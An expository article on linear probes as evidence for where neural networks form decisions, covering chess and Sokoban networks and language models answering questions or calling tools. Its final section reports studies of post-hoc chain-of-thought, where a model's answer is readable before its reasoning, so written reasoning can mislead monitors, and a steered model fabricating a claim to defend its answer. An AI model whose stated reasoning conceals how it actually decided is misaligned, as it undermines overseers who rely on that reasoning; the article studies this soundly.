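# Linear probes as evidence for where a neural network makes a decision

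## What is a linear probe, and what would it mean for a network to hold a decision in one place?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information a simple calculation can recover from it. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech, the sentiment of a sentence and the truth of a statement, among other things. They also use them to study decisions. Before a network outputs a move in a game, an answer to a question or a call to a software tool, its activity may already contain a pattern that predicts the choice, and researchers can use a probe to look for that pattern one place at a time. When they find it, they sometimes conclude that the network holds the decision at that place. That conclusion goes well beyond what the probe measured, which is only whether a simple calculation can recover the choice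 from the activity there.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and they depend on the input. How each layer computes its list is determined by another set of numbers, the weights, which stay the same after training.

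Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives its input as a row of tokens. In text a token is a word or part of one; in a navigation task it may stand for a square or for one step of a walk. For every token the transformer keeps a vector, which starts as a plain encoding of that token and to which each layer then adds something. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, write the update at layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

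h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each token separately. Because a layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, something that an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later, whether or not any later component reads it.

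For example, a transformer might steer an agent around a five-by-five grid. Its input is a record of an earlier walk through the grid, including the square that held a reward, followed by one final token for the agent's current square. It outputs one of four moves: up, down, left or right. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a network much like this one to predict the best action from a given square. Their network had three layers and represented each token as a vector of 512 numbers.

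### The probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool for looking inside deep networks. The recipe is short. Run the network on many inputs, record the vector h at one chosen place each time, and pair each h with a label, here one of the four moves. Then fit

p = softmax(Wh + b)

In the grid example, W is a table of four rows and 512 columns and b is a list of four numbers, so the probe has 2,052 adjustable numbers. Each row of W forms a weighted sum of the activations, and adding the matching entry of b gives a score for one move. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives four positive probabilities that sum to one. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to make the cross-entropy small. The cross-entropy is the average of −log(p_y) over the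 examples, where p_y is the probability that the probe gives to the labelled move. For a single example, −log(p_y) is log 4, about 1.39, if the probe gives all four moves equal probability, and about 0.11 if it gives the labelled move a probability of 0.9.

Training changes only W and b, and the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, though a poorly configured optimiser can still stop too early. The probe should be scored on held-out examples, which were not used in the fit, because two thousand adjustable numbers can match a small training set by luck.

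Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many locations at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they put one after each block of layers and tried to predict the class of the picture. The error fell at nearly every step, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the error fell because the information became easier for a linear map to extract. In the grid example, too, the input already determines the move of a deterministic network, so a powerful enough decoder could work out the move from the raw input by repeating the network's computation. A linear probe is usually too weak to do that, which is a large part of its appeal.

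There is also an architectural reason for linearity. A standard transformer ends in a linear map from the final vector to a score for each possible output, and Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any information this map uses must lie along fixed directions in the vector. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe succeeded in other runs that differed only in their random starting point. A linear probe can therefore fail on activations from which the rest of the network computes the right answer.

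### Where the "decision variable" comes from

The term "decision variable" comes from neuroscience. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, define it as the quantity that combines prior expectations, evidence and value, which a decision rule then turns into a choice. In their example, an observer tosses a coin that is either fair or weighted to land heads 60% of the time. The decision variable is a running sum, to which each head adds log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, and each tail adds log(0.4/0.5), or −0.223. Under the decision rule, the observer answers "weighted" if the sum reaches log 19 (about 2.94), answers "fair" if it reaches −2.94, and otherwise tosses again. These thresholds are set for a 5% error rate whichever coin it is.

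The best-studied candidate for such a place in the brain is the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP. Monkeys watch a cloud of dots, some of which drift together, and report the direction with an eye movement to one of two targets. As the decision forms, LIP neurons that respond to the chosen target fire faster, and their firing rate rises more steeply when more of the dots move together. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 LIP neurons at once and predicted the monkey's choice from their spike counts with a logistic decoder, which is a linear probe for two options. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probing as heavily inspired by how neuroscientists decode patterns in brain scans.

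The term "decision variable" is now used more loosely than it once was. *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a signal, decoded from a population of neurons, that predicts the coming decision. A signal can predict a choice without determining it, and when someone probes an artificial network, the dispute is over whether the signal they find determines the choice. The stricter sense is therefore the useful one for artificial networks, where a decision variable is an internal quantity whose value determines which option the network chooses.

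In the grid network, the obvious example of a decision variable is the set of four scores at the output. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for such networks, in which the output vector at the current state gives one score per action and the rule is to take the action with the highest score. A single pass has no equivalent of the stopping threshold in the coin example, since the number of layers is fixed.

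### The chosen move and the correct move

A probe learns only the distinction that its labels mark. In the grid, the labels could be the moves the network picked or the best moves, but only the network's picks bear on its decision. Much probing uses correct answers as labels instead. Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the correct class of each picture, though they noted that any labels would do. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports a probe by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B. Because the labels marked whether each statement was true, this result doesn't show what the model would have answered if asked.

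A competent network usually chooses the best move, so labels for its choice and labels for the best move nearly coincide and are easy to confuse. Suppose the network picks the best move in 900 of 1,000 held-out grids. A probe that had learned to read only the best move would match the network's choice in those 900 grids, and so would score 90% when tested as a probe of the choice. The other 100 grids distinguish the two probes, because a probe of the choice should predict the network's wrong move there, while a probe of the best move should never do so.

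The example assumes that there is one best move, but in an open grid, two moves are equally good from any square that shares neither a row nor a column with the reward. In a five-by-five grid, this is true of 16 of the 24 squares other than the reward's own. On those squares, the move the network picks is still well defined, but the correct move is not.

Experimenters can also create conditions in which the labels differ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on work by Long and colleagues, who gave language models factual statements and in one condition told them to respond incorrectly. Linear probes could predict the instructed output in every condition, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in one model and layer 21 in another. The instructed output is the model's choice only when the model complies, so this label is still a proxy. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses separate probes for the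 model's final decision whether to intervene in a situation and for the type of intervention. The label for the type is either the reference answer or the type stated in the model's own reasoning.

A neater method in neuroscience is to use trials with no correct answer, so that a decoder can't predict the choice by reading out the correct answer. *Thinking in spatial terms* notes that when the dots move at random, monkeys look to one side or the other and LIP activity still predicts which. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* reports a decoder trained on forced choices between reach targets. On trials where either target would do, it identified the monkey's choice 96% of the time for one animal and 88% for the other, in the sessions with enough trials.

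Some networks draw their output at random from the probabilities they compute. The draw happens after the last activation, so if a network gives "up" a probability of 0.6, no probe can predict the outcome correctly more than 60% of the time. The highest-scoring option, or the probability itself, is a better label than the drawn output. For one model, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models playing games, uses the probability that the model stated for an option as the label.

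### Sites

A place in a transformer, or site, is a layer paired with a token position. If the grid network reads 100 tokens of record and then the token for the agent's square, it has 303 sites, 101 in each of its three layers. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) lists an explicit observation site among the requirements for any claim about what a model represents about possible futures before it responds.

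Researchers mostly probe for decisions at the current-state site, which represents the state in which the network must choose. In the grid, this is the last token, the agent's own square. Fang and Rajan analysed that token's activity for this reason, and the network's output also comes from it.

The place to probe is the last token before the action, whatever that token is called. Fang and Rajan put the query token after the record, but Lee and colleagues, whose 2023 training method they adapted, put it first. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) also puts it first, with a fixed start token serving as the query. In a transformer of this type, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so a token at the start of the sequence has no access to the experience that the choice depends on.

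Language models rarely have a token for "the current state", so the last token before the answer is usually probed instead. How much the model has already worked out by that token varies. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* uses layer 0 as a baseline, because the choice should not yet be readable before any processing. But GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning first, and its activations are recorded after that reasoning, so even layer 0 reflects a decision already formed. Sion makes the general point that a recording taken before the output may still come after the model has committed to its choice.

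### Decodable, localised, used

Suppose a probe trained on the layer 2 activations at the agent's square correctly predicts the network's move on held-out grids. This result might be used to support three separate claims.

The decision is decodable at that site if the probe beats a suitable baseline. The baseline is needed because Alain and Bengio's probes reached error as low as 2% on handwritten digits using the layers of an untrained network. In the grid example, if the decision is decodable at a site, the probe should do well on new grids and match the network's decision even when the network is wrong. This implies nothing about the other 302 sites, where probes might do equally well.

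The decision is localised if a probe on this one site predicts it about as well as a probe on a wider set of sites, and probes on the other sites do worse. In the grid, a probe on all the layer 2 tokens together should then be barely more accurate than a probe on the agent's square, and probes on the tokens of the record should be less accurate. Localisation can fail because copies of the decision sit in many places, or because no single place has all of it. For example, one token might distinguish vertical from horizontal moves while another distinguishes up and right from down and left, so both are needed to identify the move. Fang and Rajan's results make such failures a practical concern. They found that their network stores intermediate computations in the tokens of the record and retrieves them when choosing a move, although these computations contribute to the decision and are not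 the decision itself.

Finding a signal in only one place does not establish that it was produced there, and research on LIP shows how hard it can be to settle where a signal originates. *Mechanisms of competitive selection* lists reports of decision variables in the monkey's frontal eye field, superior colliculus and basal ganglia as well as in LIP. Gold and Shadlen conceded that evidence might be summed in LIP, or summed elsewhere and only reflected in LIP. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* later concluded that the summing happens in LIP, on the grounds that an area that inherited the finished signal would be unlikely to show the earlier stages of the computation too.

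The decision is used at the site if changing it there changes what the network does. In the grid example, taking activations from a run in which the network chose "left" and putting them into the same site during a run heading for "up" should turn the output to "left". High decodability doesn't guarantee this. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites an experiment in which silencing LIP had no effect on judgements of dot motion, even though LIP neurons track the choice well in that task. Silencing did shift free choices in other studies. A network can also use a decision at a site where it isn't linearly decodable, as in the modular-division network with its MLP output.

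In a transformer with the standard output layer, two of these claims are almost trivial at the last layer of the agent's square. The move must be linearly readable there because the network's own output is a linear readout of that vector, and replacing the whole vector must replace the move. A probe's success there therefore shows only what the output layer already guarantees. Success at an earlier layer, or at a token from which the network takes no output, would be informative.

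## Where has the next move been found in networks that navigate and solve puzzles?

The most detailed searches for the next move have been in networks that play board games and solve grid puzzles. Many of these networks keep a separate vector of activations for each square of the board, so a site is a layer paired with a square, and researchers can test which square's vector encodes the next move. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the clearest signal was on the square the player is about to enter rather than the one the player occupies.

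### A later move in chess

Work on chess came first. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only two vectors from the last layer, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square where it lands, so finding the chosen move there would be uninformative. Jenner and colleagues found that a third square also mattered, several layers earlier.

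"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight doesn't move to h4.

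To test this, they used activation patching, which here meant swapping in activations from a run on a slightly altered board, for example one with a piece removed. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the difference would depend on something subtler than a simple rule of thumb. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, had an average effect of only 0.55.

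In later layers, the landing square of the first move became the most important. A single attention head in layer 12 seems to provide part of the link between this square and the landing square of the third move. When Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one attention weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first's, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy using a bilinear probe. Because this probe scored pairs of squares by combining the activations of both, the result does not show that a linear probe could find the move at one site.

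These results concern a later move that the choice depends on, not the choice itself. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work on Leela and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that Leela considers alternative lines of play and that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

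A second follow-up shows why it matters whether a probe's labels mark the correct move or the one the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations of each intermediate layer through Leela's own output stage to see which move each layer would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but the network finally played another. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step displaced it. The replacements were mostly quiet moves, and steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. On such puzzles, a probe for the correct move could succeed at a middle layer but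 fail to predict the move the network plays.

### A plan spread over a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that played on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network learned by trial and error from rewards over 250 million steps of play, without being given a simulator of the game or a search procedure. It solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

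The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory, called the cell state, that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates each square's memory using the surrounding squares and a pooled summary of the whole board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move. The output stage then uses every square at once, so the chosen move doesn't have to come from a single token or pair of squares, as it does in the transformers above.

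Bush and colleagues did not begin by asking the probe for the next move. They guessed that the network would plan in terms of individual squares, and gave every square two labels:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction of the step by which the agent (the player that the network controls) will next enter the square, or NEVER if it will not enter the square again.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or NEVER if no push from there is to come.

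The labels record what the agent did in the rest of the episode, not the best solution. They change as play proceeds, so once the agent has stepped onto a square, that square's label refers to the agent's next visit, if there is one.

To train the probes, they ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, which gave 106,600 time steps with 64 labelled squares each. They tested the probes on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Each layer had its own probes, which took the cell state after the last of the three rounds of computation as input. The smallest type, the 1×1 probe, predicted a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square. It had 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible labels.

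Bush and colleagues used macro F1 rather than accuracy, because the agent never returns to most squares and a probe could score high accuracy by always answering NEVER. For one label, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right and R is the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five labels, so the rare directions count as much as NEVER.

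As an input baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, which records only what occupies each square. For agent approach direction, the 1×1 baseline had F1 scores of 0.90 on NEVER, 0.23 on "right" and zero on the other three directions. Its macro F1 was therefore about 0.23, compared with 0.86 for the probe on the layer 2 cell state. A linear map can extract far more about the agent's future route from the network's activations than from the raw observation.

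### One square against nine

To find out whether the information was spread over neighbouring squares, Bush and colleagues also trained 3×3 probes, which predict the middle square's label from the activations of all nine squares. Each probe has 1,440 parameters. The averages of their published scores for the five labels are as follows.

| Probe reads | Agent, 1×1 | Agent, 3×3 | Box, 1×1 | Box, 3×3 |
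|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Widening the probe about doubled the baseline's score but added only 0.01 to 0.08 to the scores on the cell state. The baseline's gain makes sense because the surrounding walls and boxes limit where the agent can go. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network had already gathered the relevant information from the neighbourhood and stored the result at the square itself. Probes on 5×5 and 7×7 patches also gained little compared with their baselines.

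The baseline matters because it shows that the wider patch helps on the raw board. If it had not helped there, a small gain on the cell state might only have meant that the neighbours were irrelevant to the label.

But the comparison also favours the conclusion more than it appears to, because a probe that starts at 0.23 has much more room to improve than one that starts at 0.86. Another measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the wider patch closes. For the raw observation, that share is 30% for the agent label and 36% for the box label. In layer 2 it is 23% and 19%, so the conclusion holds there. However, it is 42% and 52% in layer 1, and 30% and 52% in layer 3. In every layer, most of what a linear probe can recover is available at one square, but in layers 1 and 3 the neighbours supply a good part of what is missing.

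The localisation this comparison supports is also spatial rather than specific to a layer, since all three layers carry the labels. It applies to one square's label at a time, while the route as a whole is spread over the board, with each square holding its own piece.

### The square that carries the immediate move

When the agent is about to step right, the approach label for that step is on the square to its right, which it will enter. The label on the agent's own square shows how the agent will next return to it, or that it never will. Reading the immediate move from these probes therefore requires checking the four squares around the agent for one whose arrow leads out of the agent's square.

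More than one arrow may lead out of the agent's square. If the agent is going to step right, return later and then go up, the squares to the right and above both have arrows leading from the agent's square. The labels don't show which step comes first. Bush and colleagues similarly point out that the agent's path is usually unclear from the plan alone.

They also tried to read future actions directly, using a probe with 10,240 parameters on a layer's entire cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. It did only slightly better than a probe on the raw observation. They concluded that the network does not linearly represent its plan as a list of actions to carry out in order. They suggest that the probe's modest success comes from what it can infer from the square labels.

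Another of their tests comes closer to the current-state site, which here is the agent's own square. They relabelled each square with the direction in which the agent would next leave it, so the label on the agent's square is its next move. The 1×1 probes did moderately worse on this label than on the approach label. We would expect this if the network stores each step on the square it leads to, but the scores cover all the squares of the board, so they don't show how well the probes did on the agent's own square.

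### Changing the route

To test whether the network uses these patterns, Bush and colleagues added the probes' weights to its activations. Adding the weight vector w for "down" to the cell state at a square should make the rest of the network process that square more like one the agent will enter by moving down.

They built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. In each level, they added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

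| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors redirected the agent in around 30% of its levels, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across sets of vectors. Evidently, an arbitrary intervention can be enough to move the agent off the short path. The trained vectors still succeeded far more often, and for the agent's path this was true in every layer.

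These interventions changed more than one site. When Bush and colleagues added only the direction vector, without altering the short route, success fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The network's next move seems to depend on both the arrow at the square it will enter and the squares it has marked to avoid.

Probes sometimes scored highest in a layer where adding a vector did not help. In another set of 200 levels, the agent had to push a box out of the way instead of onto the nearest target, and it solved none of them without extra time to compute. Adding the right vectors could make it succeed, but adding a box vector in layer 2, where the box probes scored highest, did no better than adding a random one.

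### Harder levels and a different label

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) concurrently studied a network of the same design, trained for about two billion steps. Their main criticism of Bush and colleagues' interventions was that they used handmade toy levels. They collected their own data on the hardest levels of a standard Sokoban collection, which a player can't solve by greedily pushing each box to the nearest target. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming.

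Each of their main probes took 192 numbers from one square as input, with 32 from the cell state and 32 from the output of each of the three layers. Because the layers were pooled, the probes' scores can't be used to tell which layer holds the plan. They describe their labels as the same as those of Bush and colleagues but define the agent label differently, as the direction the agent takes from a square. The label on the agent's own square is therefore its next move.

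The probe for this label had an F1 of 72.3%, and the one for box directions had 86.4%. The box probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. A box probe also reached 84.5% on a network without recurrent memory, this time reading all its layers together, so the finding is not limited to the DRC.

Their intervention differs in how hard it pushes. Bush and colleagues added the same vector w whatever the activations already were, which raises the probe's score for the label by |w|² every time. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a target score α and made the smallest change that would reach it:

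h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / |p|²

Here h is the vector of activations and p is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction. If α is 30 and the current score p·h is 4, the change raises the score by 26. If the score is already 35, the change is zero. They also set the scores for the other directions, and for "no visit", to zero. They say they needed this method, rather than the fixed addition, to see any causal effect on the hard levels.

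Even so, the effects were stronger for boxes than for the agent. Changing a box's direction made the box move accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The network often resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck, so a second measure counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without leaving the box stuck. By that measure, the figure was 82.5%. For the agent's direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

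The agent result is hard to reconcile with the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues reported, though the levels were harder and the labels and methods differed. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed only the information on the square that the box or agent currently occupied. They suspect that contradictory information left on other squares explains some of the failures, including the network's tendency to return to a better plan once the intervention stops. Bush and colleagues had overwritten the short route at the same time, and their success rate fell when they did not. Together, the results suggest that the information on the agent's square alone has limited control over where the agent goes next.

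Taufeeque and colleagues did find the next action in a more direct form. After the final round of computation, they could predict it from individual squares across the board in the last layer. They then pooled these predictions over all the squares, using averages and maximum values, and fitted the result to the choices of the network's original output stage. The pooled version matched those choices 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels not used for fitting. When they replaced the output stage with it, the network could play on boards larger than it was built for, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions.

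This seems to contradict the weak results that Bush and colleagues got from next-action probes. The difference may arise because they probed only the cell state, while the output stage reads the layer's output, a separate set of activations that Taufeeque and colleagues included in their probes. If so, the network may hold a map of future steps in its memory and turn it into a single action only at the end, when it copies that action to many squares of the board instead of storing it at one.

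### A language model in a grid world

In a language model that reads a grid as text, the last few tokens do not correspond to the squares in a comparable way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids between 7×7 and 15×15 with varying numbers of walls. The model saw the whole grid, with one token per cell, and had to move towards a goal. At each step it wrote some reasoning and then answered with one of four moves.

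The activations came from three tokens that mark the boundary between messages in the model's chat format: the end-of-message marker, the start-of-message marker and the word "assistant". They were recorded in layers 7, 15 and 23, just before the model began to reason and again just after it finished. The labels were up to ten moves that the model went on to make, whether or not they were the best ones.

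The decoders that predicted these moves were small Transformers, not linear probes. Each decoder first compressed each of the three vectors from 2,880 numbers to 1,024. It then used ten learned queries, one for each future step, to predict all ten moves at once from the three vectors. Arghal and colleagues avoided predicting the moves one at a time because a decoder given its own earlier predictions might produce a plausible path by continuing them.

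They trained the decoders on 3,000 trajectories and tested them on 300. The best decoder overall had two layers and predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time from activations taken after reasoning and 41.5% of the time from those taken before. A one-layer decoder scored 50.6% after reasoning and 45.5% before. A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones, and it did worse than the two-layer decoder after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would be correct 25% of the time, though that may not be the fairest comparison.

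The scores fell quickly when the decoder had to get several moves right in a row. With activations from before the reasoning, the two-layer decoder got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better with these activations than with those from after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the longer route and towards the immediate step. Consistent with this, the accuracy of a separate probe for the contents of the grid fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. But the model chose only one move per run, then received the updated grid and reasoned again before choosing the next. So only the first of the ten moves was decided in the run that produced the activations, and for the other nine the decoder was predicting later decisions.

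Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoders were not solving the grids themselves, because larger decoders would then have done consistently better. This gives their claim some support, but a large decoder can also do worse because it has too few training examples. The first compression step alone has about 2.9 million weights, fitted on 3,000 trajectories, whereas the 1×1 probes in Sokoban had 160 parameters and nearly seven million labelled squares. The 66.49% is therefore not directly comparable with the Sokoban scores. It also doesn't show that the decision is located at one token, since the decoder always had all three.

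The patching experiments show only a weak link between these tokens and the model's action. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, and kept only pairs where the model chose correctly in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other, at the grid tokens or at the boundaries before and after reasoning. Doing this in layer 7, 15 or 23 alone did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, and then only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 runs.

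Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the choice is not confined to any one of the three layers. This is plausible because, if only layer 15 changes at the grid tokens, later tokens can still draw on those tokens' original activations from the layers below. At the boundary after reasoning, the model can still use the written reasoning to produce its answer. The success of patching every layer is much less informative, because replacing the whole grid at every layer is close to showing the model the other grid. The move would then be expected to change wherever the decision is made.

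## Can a language model's choice be read before it is written?

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer a question or call a tool. If the choice is already fixed when the reasoning starts, the text justifies the choice instead of recording how the model made it, and could mislead anyone who monitors the model by reading it. In the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, decoders applied to activations from before the reasoning predicted the next move correctly less than half the time. Studies from 2026 report much higher scores for simpler choices, such as yes or no. The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a probe may detect the word the model is about to write, whatever the model ends up choosing.

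Men, Cao and colleagues used probes in *Unlocking the Future* (2024) to predict several steps ahead in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges piles of coloured blocks one block at a time. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the missing colour at each step of a plan. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, the models got 61% and 63% of the plans entirely right. Linear probes on the middle and upper layers predicted the colours of the next few steps to some extent, but did worse the further ahead the step was.

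Men and colleagues analysed only 400 plans that the models had completed correctly, and each puzzle in their test set had a single best solution, so their results can't separate the model's choice from the correct one.

### Yes or no, before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used the model's own answers as the probe's labels, whether or not they were correct. They tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the final colon. The model then wrote its reasoning and chose option A or B. The letter that meant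 "yes" varied at random, so the probe had to predict yes or no rather than the letter.

Their probe needs no optimiser. On 500 training examples, they averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

A test example's score is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w. Cox and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly picked "yes" example gets a higher score than a randomly picked "no" example. A probe that learned nothing would have an AUC of 0.5. The table gives the AUC at each model's best layer.

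| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

For most of these questions, probes could predict the model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning. Logic was the exception, and Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers during the reasoning. Their evidence is that reasoning improved accuracy most on logic. But averaged over the five models, the improvement was nearly the same on logic (9.7 percentage points) as on sports (9.4), where the probes did much better.

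Another of their experiments also fits this explanation poorly. They replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer straight away. For each model and task, they used 50 questions that the model had originally answered correctly. On the logic task, this changed no answers for two of the Qwen models and 2% for Gemma 2 2B, although the probes for these three models had AUCs of about 0.7. These models rarely needed the reasoning to reach their answer, yet the probe could not read the answer well at the colon. The models may have computed the answer in the few tokens after the colon, or already held it at the colon in a form that this simple probe misses.

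An answer that a probe can read early can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version that implied the opposite answer, the models switched their answers on 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions, the task on which the probes were close to perfect. The probes had found something closer to a tentative answer than to a settled decision on that task.

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction w could change the answer. During generation, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than adding random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, although at high strengths the random vectors flipped up to about half, the rate expected from guessing. In one example, the steered model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and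 used this to defend its new answer. They acknowledge that they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so the steering may have biased the final word directly instead of altering an earlier decision.

They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, which, unlike the other five models, learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Probe AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed hardly any more answers than the random vectors did.

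### Tool calls

Reasoning models do seem to show an early signal for another kind of choice, whether to call a software tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this choice in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, each example has a user's request and a list of tools, and the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The other benchmark, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that none of the available tools fit.

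The probes were logistic regressions, one for each layer and position, trained to predict what the model did. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best layer's probe had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The scores dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The early prediction agreed with the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Early predictions were also strong for GPT-OSS-20B on this task, so the weak results that Cox and colleagues got from that model are probably due in part to their questions.

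The decision may still be available to the model despite the drop. A probe at the 5% point reads one token from the middle of the text, while the model can use attention to retrieve information from the token before the reasoning.

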